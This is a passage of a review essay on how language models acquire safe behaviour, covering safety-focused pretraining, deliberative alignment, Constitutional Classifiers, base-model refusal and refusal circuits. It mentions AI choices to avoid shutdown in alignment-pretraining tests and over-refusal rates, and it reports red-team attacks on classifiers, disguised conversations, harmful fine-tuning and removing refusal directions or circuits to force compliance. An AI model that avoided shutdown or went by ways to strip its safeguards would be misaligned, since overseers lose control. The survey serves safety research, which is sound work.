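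Maini and colleagues built SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, to test the alternative. They scored web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5, then had a language model rewrite moderately unsafe text to explain its context and risks. For example, a page about a postcard of a lynching became a conversation between a parent and a child about racism. They turned the worst material into dialogues in which someone refuses a harmful request, and then into articles on why such requests are wrong. They also scattered a warning tag through unsafe passages. When SafeLM generates text, a search procedure can discard continuations that make the tag likely.

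They gave their models the same kind of safety training afterwards, and almost none of the models then answered harmful requests. The differences appeared after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Rewritten unsafe text added | 33.6% |
| Refusals also added | 25.1% |
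| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Warning tags also added | about 8% |

Removing unsafe text made the model less safe. Maini and colleagues think this is because a model that has never seen harmful material can't learn how to respond to it. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) also found that base models trained only on safe data were the least safe. With ordinary sampling, the safest were those whose safety data began after 20% or 60% of pretraining. So the successful version of this approach, like the elicitation view, depends on the model knowing about harm, but it supplies judgement along with that knowledge.

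Maini and colleagues found no increase in over-refusal on 300 harmless requests about sensitive topics. In their introduction, however, they mention a modest loss of helpfulness, and SafeLM's refusal to write about Japan in Shakespearean style suggests that the loss is real for some requests.

*Beyond Safe Data* argues that even perfectly clean training data wouldn't be enough to make a model safe, because the model can infer harmful answers from harmless facts. The researchers tested this with an invented world of drugs and their effects. "Drug B leads to heart failure" is a useful warning, but someone who wants to cause heart failure can use the same fact in reverse. The researchers removed every statement in the harmful direction and trained a small model on the rest. It still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when its response began compliantly, and 43.2% of the time after benign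 fine-tuning. Removing all mention of dangerous effects brought both figures close to zero but reduced accuracy on harmless questions from 73.5% to 53.9%.

The paper's solution makes the model judge text as it goes. A small classifier reads the pretraining documents in segments of up to about 100 words and adds a verdict after each one, either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category. An unsafe verdict ends the text. Post-training uses the same format, so the finished model keeps checking its own response and can stop partway through. In the invented world, this reduced the two rates to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75.0% accuracy on harmless questions.

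The researchers also tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model pretrained on 100 billion tokens of real text. It recognised 91.2% of unsafe responses, compared with 80.4% for a model that learned to give verdicts only in post-training. This is the fairest comparison for judging early training, since both models learned to give verdicts but began at different stages. The gap was smaller in larger models, which learned to classify better from post-training alone.

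### Stories about well-behaved AI

Pretraining can also affect how a model expects an AI system to behave. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens each. About 1% of one model's training text consisted of added synthetic articles, stories and other documents in which AI systems face a tempting bad option and choose well. They tested the models with questions that offered an AI assistant two actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it.

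The ordinary base model chose the bad action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents chose it 9% of the time. When the researchers instead removed text about AI, the rate was 31%. They had generated the documents from the test questions, so they also tried questions with no matching documents, and the rate fell from 40% to 6%. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with the added documents. Adding the documents lowered scores on tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

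Tice and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between two written options is very different from behaving well while carrying out a task. They also left out reasoning training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* suggests that both omissions are serious. OpenAI trained a model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misbehaving AI. The model behaved worse on questions close to the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. In more realistic tests of chat and tool use, it made little difference whether the documents showed AI behaving well or badly.

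Other experiments have been more successful, and *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports mixed evidence on whether such effects last. In one study it reviews, training a model on documents about its principles improved its behaviour in unfamiliar tasks, and the improvement survived reinforcement learning. But it would be premature to expect that well-chosen text, at 1% of the training data, will make a modern reasoning model safe.

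### Teaching the rules themselves

Developers also want models to follow rules that the models could not learn from general text. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company taught its o-series reasoning models the text of its safety policies. In earlier methods, people or models used such rules to label good and bad responses, and the trained model had to infer the rules from the labels.

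OpenAI begins with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, without any safety data. It puts the relevant policy in the model's prompt and collects the model's reasoning and answer. It then deletes the policy from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the examples that pass a filter, so the model learns to recall and apply the policy without seeing it. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a scorer with access to the policies grades the model's answers. OpenAI reported that o1, trained in this way, refused more disguised harmful requests than GPT-4o and fewer harmless ones.

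The procedure resembles elicitation because the model generates its own examples after being given an instruction, much as in Erichson and Dong's self-distillation. But OpenAI's instructions contain new information. A model may learn from its pretraining data that untraceable payments help criminals, but it can't learn there where a particular company draws the line between explaining payment systems and helping someone hide from the police, or how the company wants it to word a refusal.

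*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) examined the effects of passing this kind of reasoning to other models. Seven reasoning models served as teachers and six chat models as students, in 42 combinations. Bigger teachers didn't reliably produce safer students. In a test where another model repeatedly revised its harmful requests, the attack success rate against one student fell from 68% to 18%, but the rate against another fell only from 88% to 68%.

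The students often seemed inconsistent. Pathmanathan and Huang drew eight responses to each harmful request and found many cases where a single response had been harmful but most of the eight were safe. The harmful responses stayed closer than the safe ones to what the student would have written before the training, both in their token probabilities and in the activations at the last token. Pathmanathan and Huang call this earlier version the "base model", although it was already a post-trained chat model.

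They used the pattern to pick, from the eight responses, the one whose activations least resembled the earlier model's. On three tests, this cut the attack success rate by 28% to 35% on average, relative to its previous value. After further reinforcement learning, the reduction was 22% to 48%. Before that extra training, scores fell by about 8% for mathematics and 11% for general knowledge. These are substantial losses for a method that also needs eight responses instead of one.

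Pathmanathan and Huang conclude that the unsafe answers come from the earlier model, whose behaviour the new reasoning hasn't replaced. That's plausible, but similarity to the earlier model isn't enough to establish it. The training taught students to refuse, so any response that fails to refuse may look more like the earlier model, whatever caused the failure. However, choosing responses in the same way barely helped models with ordinary instruction training, which also teaches refusal. The result suggests that supplying good reasoning can leave the old behaviour in place.

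### A safeguard around the model

If a model's training is the only protection, a user can defeat it by persuading the model to make a mistake, however thorough the training was. Developers can avoid relying on the model alone by having a separate system check the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system built by Anthropic with two classifiers, one that reads the user's prompt and one that reads the response as the model writes it.

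The most important argument for an external safety system is that its failures may be independent of the model's. Suppose a model complies with 5% of harmful requests and a classifier misses 2%. If the failures are unrelated, only 0.1% of harmful requests get past both. In practice the failures will overlap somewhat, because a cleverly worded request can mislead both, and attackers will look for such requests. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* states this concern in its title. Developers therefore have to measure how independent the failures are.

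Separate classifiers are also easier to update. Anthropic lists harmful and acceptable kinds of content in a document it calls a constitution, and uses a language model to generate training examples from it. If a new danger appears, the company can change the document and retrain the classifiers without retraining the main model.

Finally, a classifier's performance is fairly easy to measure. It scores each conversation, so a developer can choose the threshold for blocking and count how much real traffic it blocks. The developer can also pay people to try to get past it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) did this for a series of systems at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers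 to more than five questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Their tests of the older design found that checking prompts and responses separately could miss harmful conversations, because each half could look harmless without the other. They replaced it with an "exchange classifier" that reads the response together with the prompt. This worked better but took 50% more compute, so they added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to a classifier that needs more compute. In the final version, the first check is a probe on the main model's activations.

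| System | Computing cost relative to the older design | High-risk vulnerabilities / attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and response classifiers | 100% | 13 / 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 / 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 27.8% | 5 / 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 / 198,000 | 0.050% |

People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, which protected Claude Sonnet 4.5. Nobody found a method that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions. The reduction in computation is clear, but the apparent gain in robustness rests on very few vulnerabilities. Attackers found one in the final system in 198,000 attempts. They would have found about two at the two-stage system's rate, and only about four at the older system's rate. Specialists working outside the paid programme also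 broke the two-stage system completely, with considerable effort and automated tools.

A classifier can be useful even when someone gets past it. Two methods of disguising conversations reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. An attacker who must use such a method therefore gets less capable help, though the difference between the two figures suggests that better disguises may reduce accuracy less.

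### What the safeguard costs

Computation used to be a serious objection to supplying safety from outside. The system Anthropic described in 2025 increased the computation needed to run the model by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. The probe has almost eliminated the extra computation. A probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

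False alarms remain a problem even at a refusal rate of 0.05%, which means one refusal in 2,000 conversations, or 50,000 a day for a service that handles 100 million. Some of those refusals will be correct, but the errors probably fall unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so chemists and biologists may receive many of the mistaken refusals. The low rate is also for a system that screens only for help with weapons of mass destruction. A system that also covered fraud, harassment and self-harm would encounter many more borderline conversations.

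The largest limitation applies to models with public weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the classifier. The effects of deeper training remain in the downloaded weights, but further training can weaken them. The self-checking model in *Beyond Safe Data* resisted further training well when its developer could add safety examples to the training data and prompt the model to begin each check. Without those two measures, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 0% to 20.75% after benign fine-tuning, and from 7% to 79.5% after training on harmful examples.

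### How the elicitation side replies

Supporters of elicitation can use much of this evidence themselves. Qi and colleagues' base models had no safety training, yet they produced safe text once a response began with a refusal. The models could already continue a refusal, so shallow alignment may only mean that developers have been eliciting this ability at one point in the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) adds that a model's internal signal of harm gets stronger as a harmful response continues, which later cues could draw on. This argument is sound but limited, because continuing a refusal is easier than knowing when to refuse. An apology made Wang and colleagues' base model refuse most harmless requests too.

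One could reply similarly to Pathmanathan and Huang's results. If most of a student's eight responses are safe, the student can already respond safely and only needs to do so consistently. But those students had just been through safety training, so we can infer little from their safe responses about what the models could do beforehand.

The computing required is a stronger objection to changing pretraining. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics processor, while R1-ACT needed 90 minutes on one card. Most people who adapt a model didn't pretrain it and can't start again. But it may be enough to change only the end of base-model training. When Tice and colleagues added their documents only in the last 1% of that training, the post-trained model chose badly 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the documents were present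 throughout.

That result also brings the two approaches closer together. According to the persona selection model, documents about well-behaved AI would make a good Assistant more probable before post-training begins, and a few examples could then elicit it. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) deliberately combines the two steps by training a model first on documents discussing the principles it should follow, then on examples of the desired behaviour. In a toy experiment, the documents determined which values the later examples brought out. Two models were trained on the same examples of cheese preferences, but one had first been trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by loyalty to American products. Each model extended its own explanation to new cases.

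Outside safeguards are also compatible with elicitation. Anthropic's probe uses information about harm that the main model has already computed. It was trained on the same kind of data as Anthropic's external classifiers, but its scores agreed less closely with theirs than theirs did with each other. Combining the probe with a small external classifier worked better than combining two external classifiers. So the knowledge that In and colleagues want a model to use in its own reasoning can also help a separate system stop the model.

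## Is the safety behaviour there before anyone elicits it?

The case for eliciting safety assumes a model already has the behaviour, but "already has" can mean different things. A base model that refuses half of harmful requests has the behaviour in an obvious sense. A model that never refuses might still have it if one sentence in the prompt made it refuse reliably. If the model needed a million examples of refusals, most people would say training had taught it to refuse.

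*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) says that training elicits a behaviour if it makes one the model can already reach more likely, and creates a behaviour if it expands the set the model can reach. The type of training doesn't determine which of these happens. Good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, while reinforcement learning may only amplify what the base model could already do. But "reachable" is hard to define, because a base model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, including a careful refusal and a harmful answer.

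### Measuring presence by the length of a program

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put a number on how much a model contributes to a task. They define a task T by the inputs that can occur and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

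C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

They then allow the program to use a model's weights, θ:

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P using θ) ≥ δ }

The information the model contains about the task is the first quantity minus the second. For school mathematics, a program without a model would have to interpret English, plan a solution and calculate the answer, whereas a program with access to a good model might need only a prompt.

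Vergara-Browne and colleagues write a short Python script and measure its total length, including everything stored in it. The script can contain a prompt, compressed examples for fine-tuning the model, or a set of LoRA weights. The base models they tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the school mathematics problems. A script of 4,358 bits, or about 545 characters of plain text, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%.

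This definition makes presence a matter of degree, because a model may need little information to reach one level of performance and much more to reach another. SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 6 gigabytes. A claim that a model already has an ability should therefore include how well the model can perform and how much information it needs to perform that well. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled place to put a threshold, so they report the whole trade-off between performance and information.

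They tested mathematics, translation from English to French, and instruction following, but not safety. Applying the definition to safety requires a carefully chosen score. If the score counts only refusals of harmful requests, a one-line program that always prints an apology gets 100% without any model. The task then has almost no complexity, so a model can't contain much information about it. If the score also counts answers to harmless requests, a program without a model would have to be long, and a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones could make it much shorter. Evidence for latent safety therefore has to include results on harmless requests.

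The measurements also give only upper bounds, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program. Finding a short program that works proves that the behaviour is easy to reach, but the behaviour may still be present if a search fails to find one.

### Base models that refuse

The simplest evidence comes from giving harmful requests to base models. *Base LLMs refuse too* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) did this with 100 requests, using Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). On average, the base models refused 48% of them, compared with 90% for the corresponding chat models. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

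The exact refusal rate means little, because a base model's behaviour depends heavily on how researchers format the conversation. Gemma mostly repeated the request or wrote nonsense when given its usual chat format, so Kissane and colleagues had to adjust the format before testing the model. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model refused only 21% of a different set of 100 harmful requests.

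Kissane and colleagues also asked whether base and chat models refuse by the same internal mechanism. They found a "refusal direction" in each model by comparing its average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the direction from either the base or the chat model made the base models refuse more than 88% of harmful requests. Removing it from the Qwen and Gemma base models almost eliminated their refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had reinforced a mechanism these two models already had.

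Du and colleagues ran the reverse test, taking the refusal direction from a base model and applying it to the finished model. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1.

| Change to the finished chat model | Using its own direction | Using the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|
| Direction removed: harmful requests refused (98% before) | 1% | 95% |
| Direction added: harmless requests refused (0% before) | 100% | 8% |

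The base model's refusal direction barely affected the chat model. Du and colleagues found similarly limited transfer in the Qwen and Gemma models that Kissane and colleagues had studied. By contrast, a direction that tracks whether a statement is true worked about equally well whether it came from the base model or the chat model. So the chat model's refusal direction can affect a base model, but the chat model mostly relies on something that the base model's direction lacks.

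Olmo 3's developer published versions of the model from throughout training, so researchers can see when this difference arises. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* found a cosine of 0.155 between the refusal directions of the base and finished models. The cosine for unrelated directions with similar statistics seldom exceeded 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor of the later mechanism. This precursor stabilised late in pretraining but barely moved closer to the finished model's refusal direction, with the cosine staying between 0.139 and 0.155 over 13 late checkpoints.

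The directions representing moral content, by contrast, were almost fully formed by the end of pretraining, and their cosine with the base version was still 0.757 after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the first step of the elicitation argument, that the model understands harm before post-training. The contrast counts against the stronger claim that the disposition to refuse is already there in the same form. A low cosine alone wouldn't settle this, since training could move an existing behaviour to a new direction, but Du and colleagues' interventions also count against the stronger claim.

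### Refusals copied from other chatbots

A base model may refuse because its training data contains refusals by earlier chatbots. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 were both released after ChatGPT, and many of their refusals looked like a chatbot's. Readers of the post also pointed out that Google had filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's training data. Qwen's developers had trained Qwen 2 on text generated by earlier Qwen models and on examples of instructions with answers, and may have done something similar for Qwen 1.5. These "base" models may therefore already have had some of the training that turns a model into an assistant.

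LLaMA 1 is a better test because all the web pages in its training data predate ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, so a base model can refuse without having read ChatGPT's refusals. Pythia, another older model, refused 13% in a check reported in the comments on the post.

But LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, while the chat model built on it gave long moral explanations. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction often made it claim that it didn't understand the request or couldn't help. Removing the direction didn't stop it from refusing, though this had worked on the two newer base models. Kissane and colleagues suggest that chat training changed the mechanism more in this model than in the others.

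Ordinary human writing therefore seems to be enough to give a model some tendency to refuse. The evidence that post-training merely strengthens an existing mechanism comes only from the newer models, whose training data may have included chatbot refusals or been filtered for safety. LLaMA 1 may also have differed because it was a weaker model, and one older model isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

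Pythia's refusal rate also depended on the prompt, rising from 13% to 100% when the prompt included an introduction describing an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". The introduction doesn't mention harm, so the model must have associated refusing with this kind of character. One reader remarked that a base model would probably predict less scrupulous behaviour from a "henchman" than from an "assistant", which is close to the persona selection model. However, many of Pythia's refusals were claims of incompetence, and the comment gives no refusal rate for harmless requests, so the prompt may have made it refuse those too.

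### How SafeEvo finds a refusal circuit

Refusal rates show how often a base model refuses, but not whether a distinct part of it produces the refusals. In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for what they call a *refusal circuit*, a small set of components that can produce refusals by itself. Before any intervention, Llama 3 refused 48.04% of the harmful requests in one test, Qwen 2.5 refused 35.15%, and Mistral refused 15.63%.

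Their search covers the MLP blocks, the parts of a language model that process each token separately. Each block contains three weight matrices, and Yu and colleagues treat every row of every matrix as a unit that they can switch off. The search works as follows:

1. Freeze all the model's weights and give each unit an adjustable score between 0 and 1.
2. Keep the units that score above 0.5 and switch off the others. Leave the attention layers, which move information between tokens, fully on.
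3. Adjust the scores so that the model with only the kept units writes refusals to 100 harmful requests.
4. At the same time, adjust them so that the model with only the *other* units writes harmful answers to those requests.
5. Penalise high scores, so that the search discards units it doesn't need.
6. After 50 updates, take the highest-scoring units as the circuit, between about 7,700 and 10,400 of them depending on the model.

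If m is the set of scores, the search minimises:

L(m) = L_refuse(m) + L_comply(1 − m) + 0.05 × S(m)

L_refuse is small when the kept units give the refusals a high probability, L_comply is small when the remaining units give the harmful answers a high probability, and S is the sum of the average scores in each matrix. Without L_comply, the search could make L_refuse small by keeping a large part of the model, including units unrelated to refusal.

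The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of each model's parameters. With only the circuit's MLP units switched on, all three models refused 100% of harmful requests from a dataset that the search hadn't used. With only the other units switched on, they refused none.

Yu and colleagues then removed the circuits and tested the models on 159 requests from HarmBench. Refusal rates fell to between 0% and 0.63%. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers, including when the researchers instead removed the same number of randomly chosen units.

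| Model | Intact | Circuit removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 48.4% | 91.2% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 32.7% | 88.7% | 64.2% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 42.1% | 88.1% | 35.2% |

Removing the circuit roughly doubled the rate for Llama and Mistral and nearly tripled it for Qwen. The Llama result is the strongest, because removing random units from that model made almost no difference. In Qwen, removing random units was enough to produce more than half of the increase. The Mistral model was an instruction-tuned version, so its result is little evidence of what exists before post-training. The experiment tried only one random selection of units per model, so it's unknown how much the effect varies between selections.

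### Does the search find a circuit or build one?

The search never changes the model's weights, but choosing which units to keep is itself a form of training. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) used such learned selections to investigate what a trained model contains. Earlier work shows that the results need careful interpretation. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) learned which weights to keep in networks with random, untrained weights. According to *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), the selected parts reached 65.4% accuracy on an image test with ten categories, where guessing would score 10%. A random network has no useful ability to recognise the images, so the selection must have created that ability.

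Task complexity gives a rough idea of how much selecting units can add. Llama 3 has about a million units of the kind SafeEvo searches, and specifying which 10,376 to keep takes up to about 84,000 bits. That is nearly 20 times the length of the program that raised Olmo 3's mathematics score to 72.2%. Encoding a stock apology would take only a small fraction of those bits.

All 100 requests used in the search were harmful, so the circuit didn't have to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A circuit that apologises whatever the user writes would fit those requests perfectly, and would also refuse 100% of the harmful requests in the later test. Yu and colleagues never tested the isolated circuits on harmless requests. They measured over-refusal only in complete models, before and after further safety training.

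I would expect an isolated circuit to refuse many harmless requests too.

More than 99% of the MLP units are switched off, which probably damages the model's ability to understand what the user wants. The circuits also refuse far more often than the intact models they come from, so the search has at least amplified the behaviour.

The removal experiment is better evidence, because the base models refused when intact and stopped refusing without the circuit. But the search had also trained the remaining units to give harmful answers, so the models' compliance partly reflects that training. The compliance carried over to new requests, so the removed units matter for more than the search's 100 examples. Those units could be the source of the models' refusals, or removing them could make the models more compliant in general.

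Repeated searches on the same version of Llama produced different circuits. The average overlap between two circuits, meaning the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one, was 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 41% of their units, compared with about 1% for random selections. The search therefore detects something real about the model, but it doesn't identify a single definite circuit.

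Yu and colleagues interpret the low overlap as redundancy, meaning that several circuits can each produce refusals. That fits poorly with their removal experiment, because a model with several independent refusal circuits should keep refusing after losing one, unless they all depend on the same few units. Refusal may instead be spread across much of the model, with each search finding a different set of units that can produce it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that this problem is common when researchers look for mechanisms by intervening on a network, because many incompatible explanations can account for the same behaviour.

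A training experiment gives the circuits some further support. Yu and colleagues safety-trained Llama by changing only the circuit's units, and its rate of harmful answers on HarmBench fell to an average of 5.5% over four runs. When they trained the same number of random units instead, the rate was 20.3%. This suggests that the circuit is a better place to train refusals, but it doesn't show that the circuit produced them before the training.

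The improvement didn't extend to every kind of harmful request. In one run, harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 50.3% to 5.7%, but on harmful requests worded to resemble harmless ones, they fell only from 64.5% to 62.0%. Ordinary LoRA training reduced that rate to 50.5%, but the model then refused 18.8% of harmless requests instead of 1.6%. Training the circuit may have tied refusal more closely to obviously harmful wording than to harm itself.

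### Telling eliciting from teaching

If a behaviour is latent, a model should need very little information to start showing it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs during training. Before the model trains on each example, they record ℓᵢ, the number of bits it needs to encode the correct answer. This is −log₂ of the probability it gives to that answer. They then subtract L, the average number of bits the finished model needs for a new example, and add up the differences:

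Excess description length = Σ (ℓᵢ − L)

Suppose a model must choose between refusing and answering, and at first gives each a probability of 50%. Encoding each correct choice then takes one bit. If the code length drops to 0.1 bits per choice after ten examples, the model has absorbed about 10 × 0.9 = 9 bits. If the drop comes only after 1,000 examples, the model has absorbed about 900 bits.

*Bits That Count* applied this measure to real models and found that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it. In many cases, a single example elicited much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could close up to half of a performance gap. The tasks listed in *Bits That Count* include arithmetic, science questions and instruction following,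 but not refusal.

Safe behaviour that takes little information to produce wasn't necessarily latent, because some new behaviours, such as always apologising, are also easy to teach. Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn the format of an answer quickly, and that this can look like learning an ability. Refusals have an especially predictable format, so a test should score the choice between refusing and answering separately from the wording.

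The most useful control would be the same amount of training on an unrelated behaviour. For example, researchers could copy the format of R1-ACT's 1,000 examples but train the model to decline requests about cooking, a topic it understands but has no particular reason to avoid. If the model learned to decline cooking requests as quickly and as selectively as harmful ones, R1-ACT's success would be evidence that it understood harm, but not that it was already disposed to refuse. If it needed much less training to refuse harmful requests, the difference would measure that disposition. The same control would help to interpret results from models that recover their refusals after a few examples.

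SafeEvo could use a similar control by searching for a circuit that gives an unrelated stock reply. If under 1% of the model could also produce that reply every time, the 100% refusal rate would be weak evidence about safety.

A developer could find out how much of the safety behaviour comes from earlier chatbots by pretraining the same model twice, removing chatbot conversations and written refusals from one copy's data. The filter would have to keep descriptions of harm. Maini and colleagues found that removing unsafe text made a model less safe, so a filter that also removed those descriptions would mix up two effects. Pretraining is expensive, but Olmo 3's data is public, so researchers outside the company that built a model could run the experiment.

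Testing a method on randomly initialised models shows how much of a result it can produce without pretraining. In Vergara-Browne and colleagues' experiments, the best mathematics score with the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was 67.6% after pretraining and 1.1% with random weights. For instruction following, the scores were 68.5% and 26.6%, so a substantial part of that score didn't depend on pretraining. *Break It Down* (2023) repeated a search similar to SafeEvo's on random models, and some of its apparent circuits were no better than those it found in the random models.

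Random models are also a useful control for probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that probes can be surprisingly accurate on random models, but that the number of bits needed to encode the answers clearly separates trained models from random ones. A random model is a weak comparison, however, because it can't write English. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends comparisons with partly trained models, which could show whether refusal becomes easier to elicit as a model learns more about harm.

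Researchers would also need a comparison case in which the behaviour is known to be latent. Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, trained models to hide abilities until the user gives a password, then tested methods of bringing the abilities out without it. Researchers could hide selective refusal in the same way and measure how much training it takes to recover. If a base model needed about as little training to refuse selectively as the password-locked model did, that would be strong evidence for latent safety. Needing as much training as a model learning to decline cooking questions would suggest that post-training had supplied the disposition to refuse.

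## Why a model that recognises harm may still comply

A language model can explain in one conversation why something is harmful and help someone do it in the next. *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026) measured how often this happens in five open-weight models with 12 to 70 billion parameters, using 20 scenarios in each of seven areas. Each scenario had two versions, the first a request to identify the harm and recommend protections, and the second a request for help in committing it. In the table, "gap" is the share of cases where a model clearly identified the harm in the first version and gave substantial guidance in the second.

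| Area | Requests for help that produced harmful guidance | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Human trafficking | 14.7% | 4% |
| Corruption | 21.7% | 13% |
| Environmental crime | 24.7% | 14% |
| Election manipulation | 25.0% | 14% |
| Labour abuses | 49.7% | 39% |
| Scientific fraud | 69.7% | 53% |
| Surveillance | 85.7% | 79% |

The models refused most often in areas with dedicated criminal laws and agencies to enforce them, though Bugaud doesn't claim that the laws caused this. Rates also varied within areas. In the labour scenarios, the models never helped exploit migrants but helped monitor workers 84.4% of the time. Five commercial models gave harmful guidance much less often, from 0.2% on average for Claude Opus 4.7 to 12.6% for GPT-4.1, but Bugaud tested them inside a product with its own safeguards.

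The two versions were separate conversations, so a model that identified a harm when asked may not have considered it while designing a surveillance system. Its developer may also never have trained it to refuse such designs, in which case its compliance was not a failure of safety training.

### Recognition and refusal inside the model

Experiments on activations show how a model can recognise harm without refusing. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 of one model separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUC of 0.946. In two examples where the probe strongly indicated harm, changing a single decision about a later layer switched the final answer between safe and unsafe. *HARC* (2026) found that the directions for harmfulness and refusal in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 were closely aligned in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late ones.

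Recognising harm often does lead to refusal. *Knowing without Acting* (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 and Mistral models towards a harmful reading of ambiguous requests, and the models refused in more than 93% of the cases where the reading changed. But without the attention heads (parts of the attention layers) that carry the refusal signal, even very strong steering towards recognising harm produced no extra refusals. Refusal therefore needs both recognition of harm and a working connection from that recognition to the refusal signal.

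Training a model to reason often weakens the connection between recognising harm and refusing. Researchers have proposed three explanations: the model's reasoning ability masks its safety mechanisms, the model loses its tendency to refuse just before it answers, or its reasoning produces justifications for complying.

### Does reasoning mask safety?

Li, Si and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* that reasoning training masks a model's earlier safety mechanisms but leaves them intact. They think the training makes the habit of solving problems so strong that it takes over, even when the request is harmful. Wang also describes post-training as masking safety rather than erasing it in *Finding & Reactivating Safety Mechanisms of Post-Trained LLMs*, a talk about the same work.

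The researchers' first evidence came from prompts that encourage safe behaviour. On the JailbreakBench test, three such prompts reduced the harmful answers of the 7-billion-parameter distilled R1 model from 45% to between 23% and 34%. Its accuracy on school mathematics also fell, from 92% to between 81% and 87%. This trade-off suggested that safety and reasoning might compete, so they tried switching off the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning.

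They scored the importance of each weight w as:

s = |w| × ‖x‖

Here ‖x‖ is the size of the input that the weight receives across a set of example texts. A weight gets a high score if it is large and its input is strong. The researchers then chose which weights to switch off:

1. Score the weights on reasoning problems and take the top 40%.
2. Score them again on safety data built from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and take the top 30%.
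3. Switch off the weights that are in the reasoning set but not in the safety set.

This set difference is meant to isolate weights that matter only for reasoning. Switching them off clearly reduced harmful answers in both the 7-billion- and 8-billion-parameter R1 models, while switching off a random 20% of weights made almost no difference.

A model without its reasoning weights isn't much use, so Li and colleagues developed *SafeReAct*, which trains the intact model to imitate the pruned one only on harmful requests. Its loss has two parts:

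L_align = Σ ‖h(harmful request) − h_pruned(harmful request + reminder)‖

L_retain = Σ ‖h(reasoning problem) − h_original(reasoning problem)‖

Each h is a set of activations, and the sums run over every fifth layer. L_align makes the model's activations on harmful requests resemble those of the pruned model, which also sees a reminder not to generate harmful content. L_retain keeps the activations on reasoning problems close to what they were before. At step t of T, the total loss is:

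L = α × [(1 − t/2T) × L_align + (t/2T) × L_retain]

Training therefore starts with all the weight on safety and ends with equal weight on both parts. It takes 300 steps with a rank-16 LoRA and needs harmful requests but no written refusals. The table shows the results before and after training.

| Model | Harmful answers, JailbreakBench | Harmful answers, AdvBench | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
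| R1, 7 billion parameters | 45% → 1% | 29% → 0% | 92% → 91% |
| R1, 8 billion | 33% → 0% | 29% → 1% | 88% → 87% |
| R1, 14 billion | 23% → 0% | 21% → 1% | 94% → 94% |
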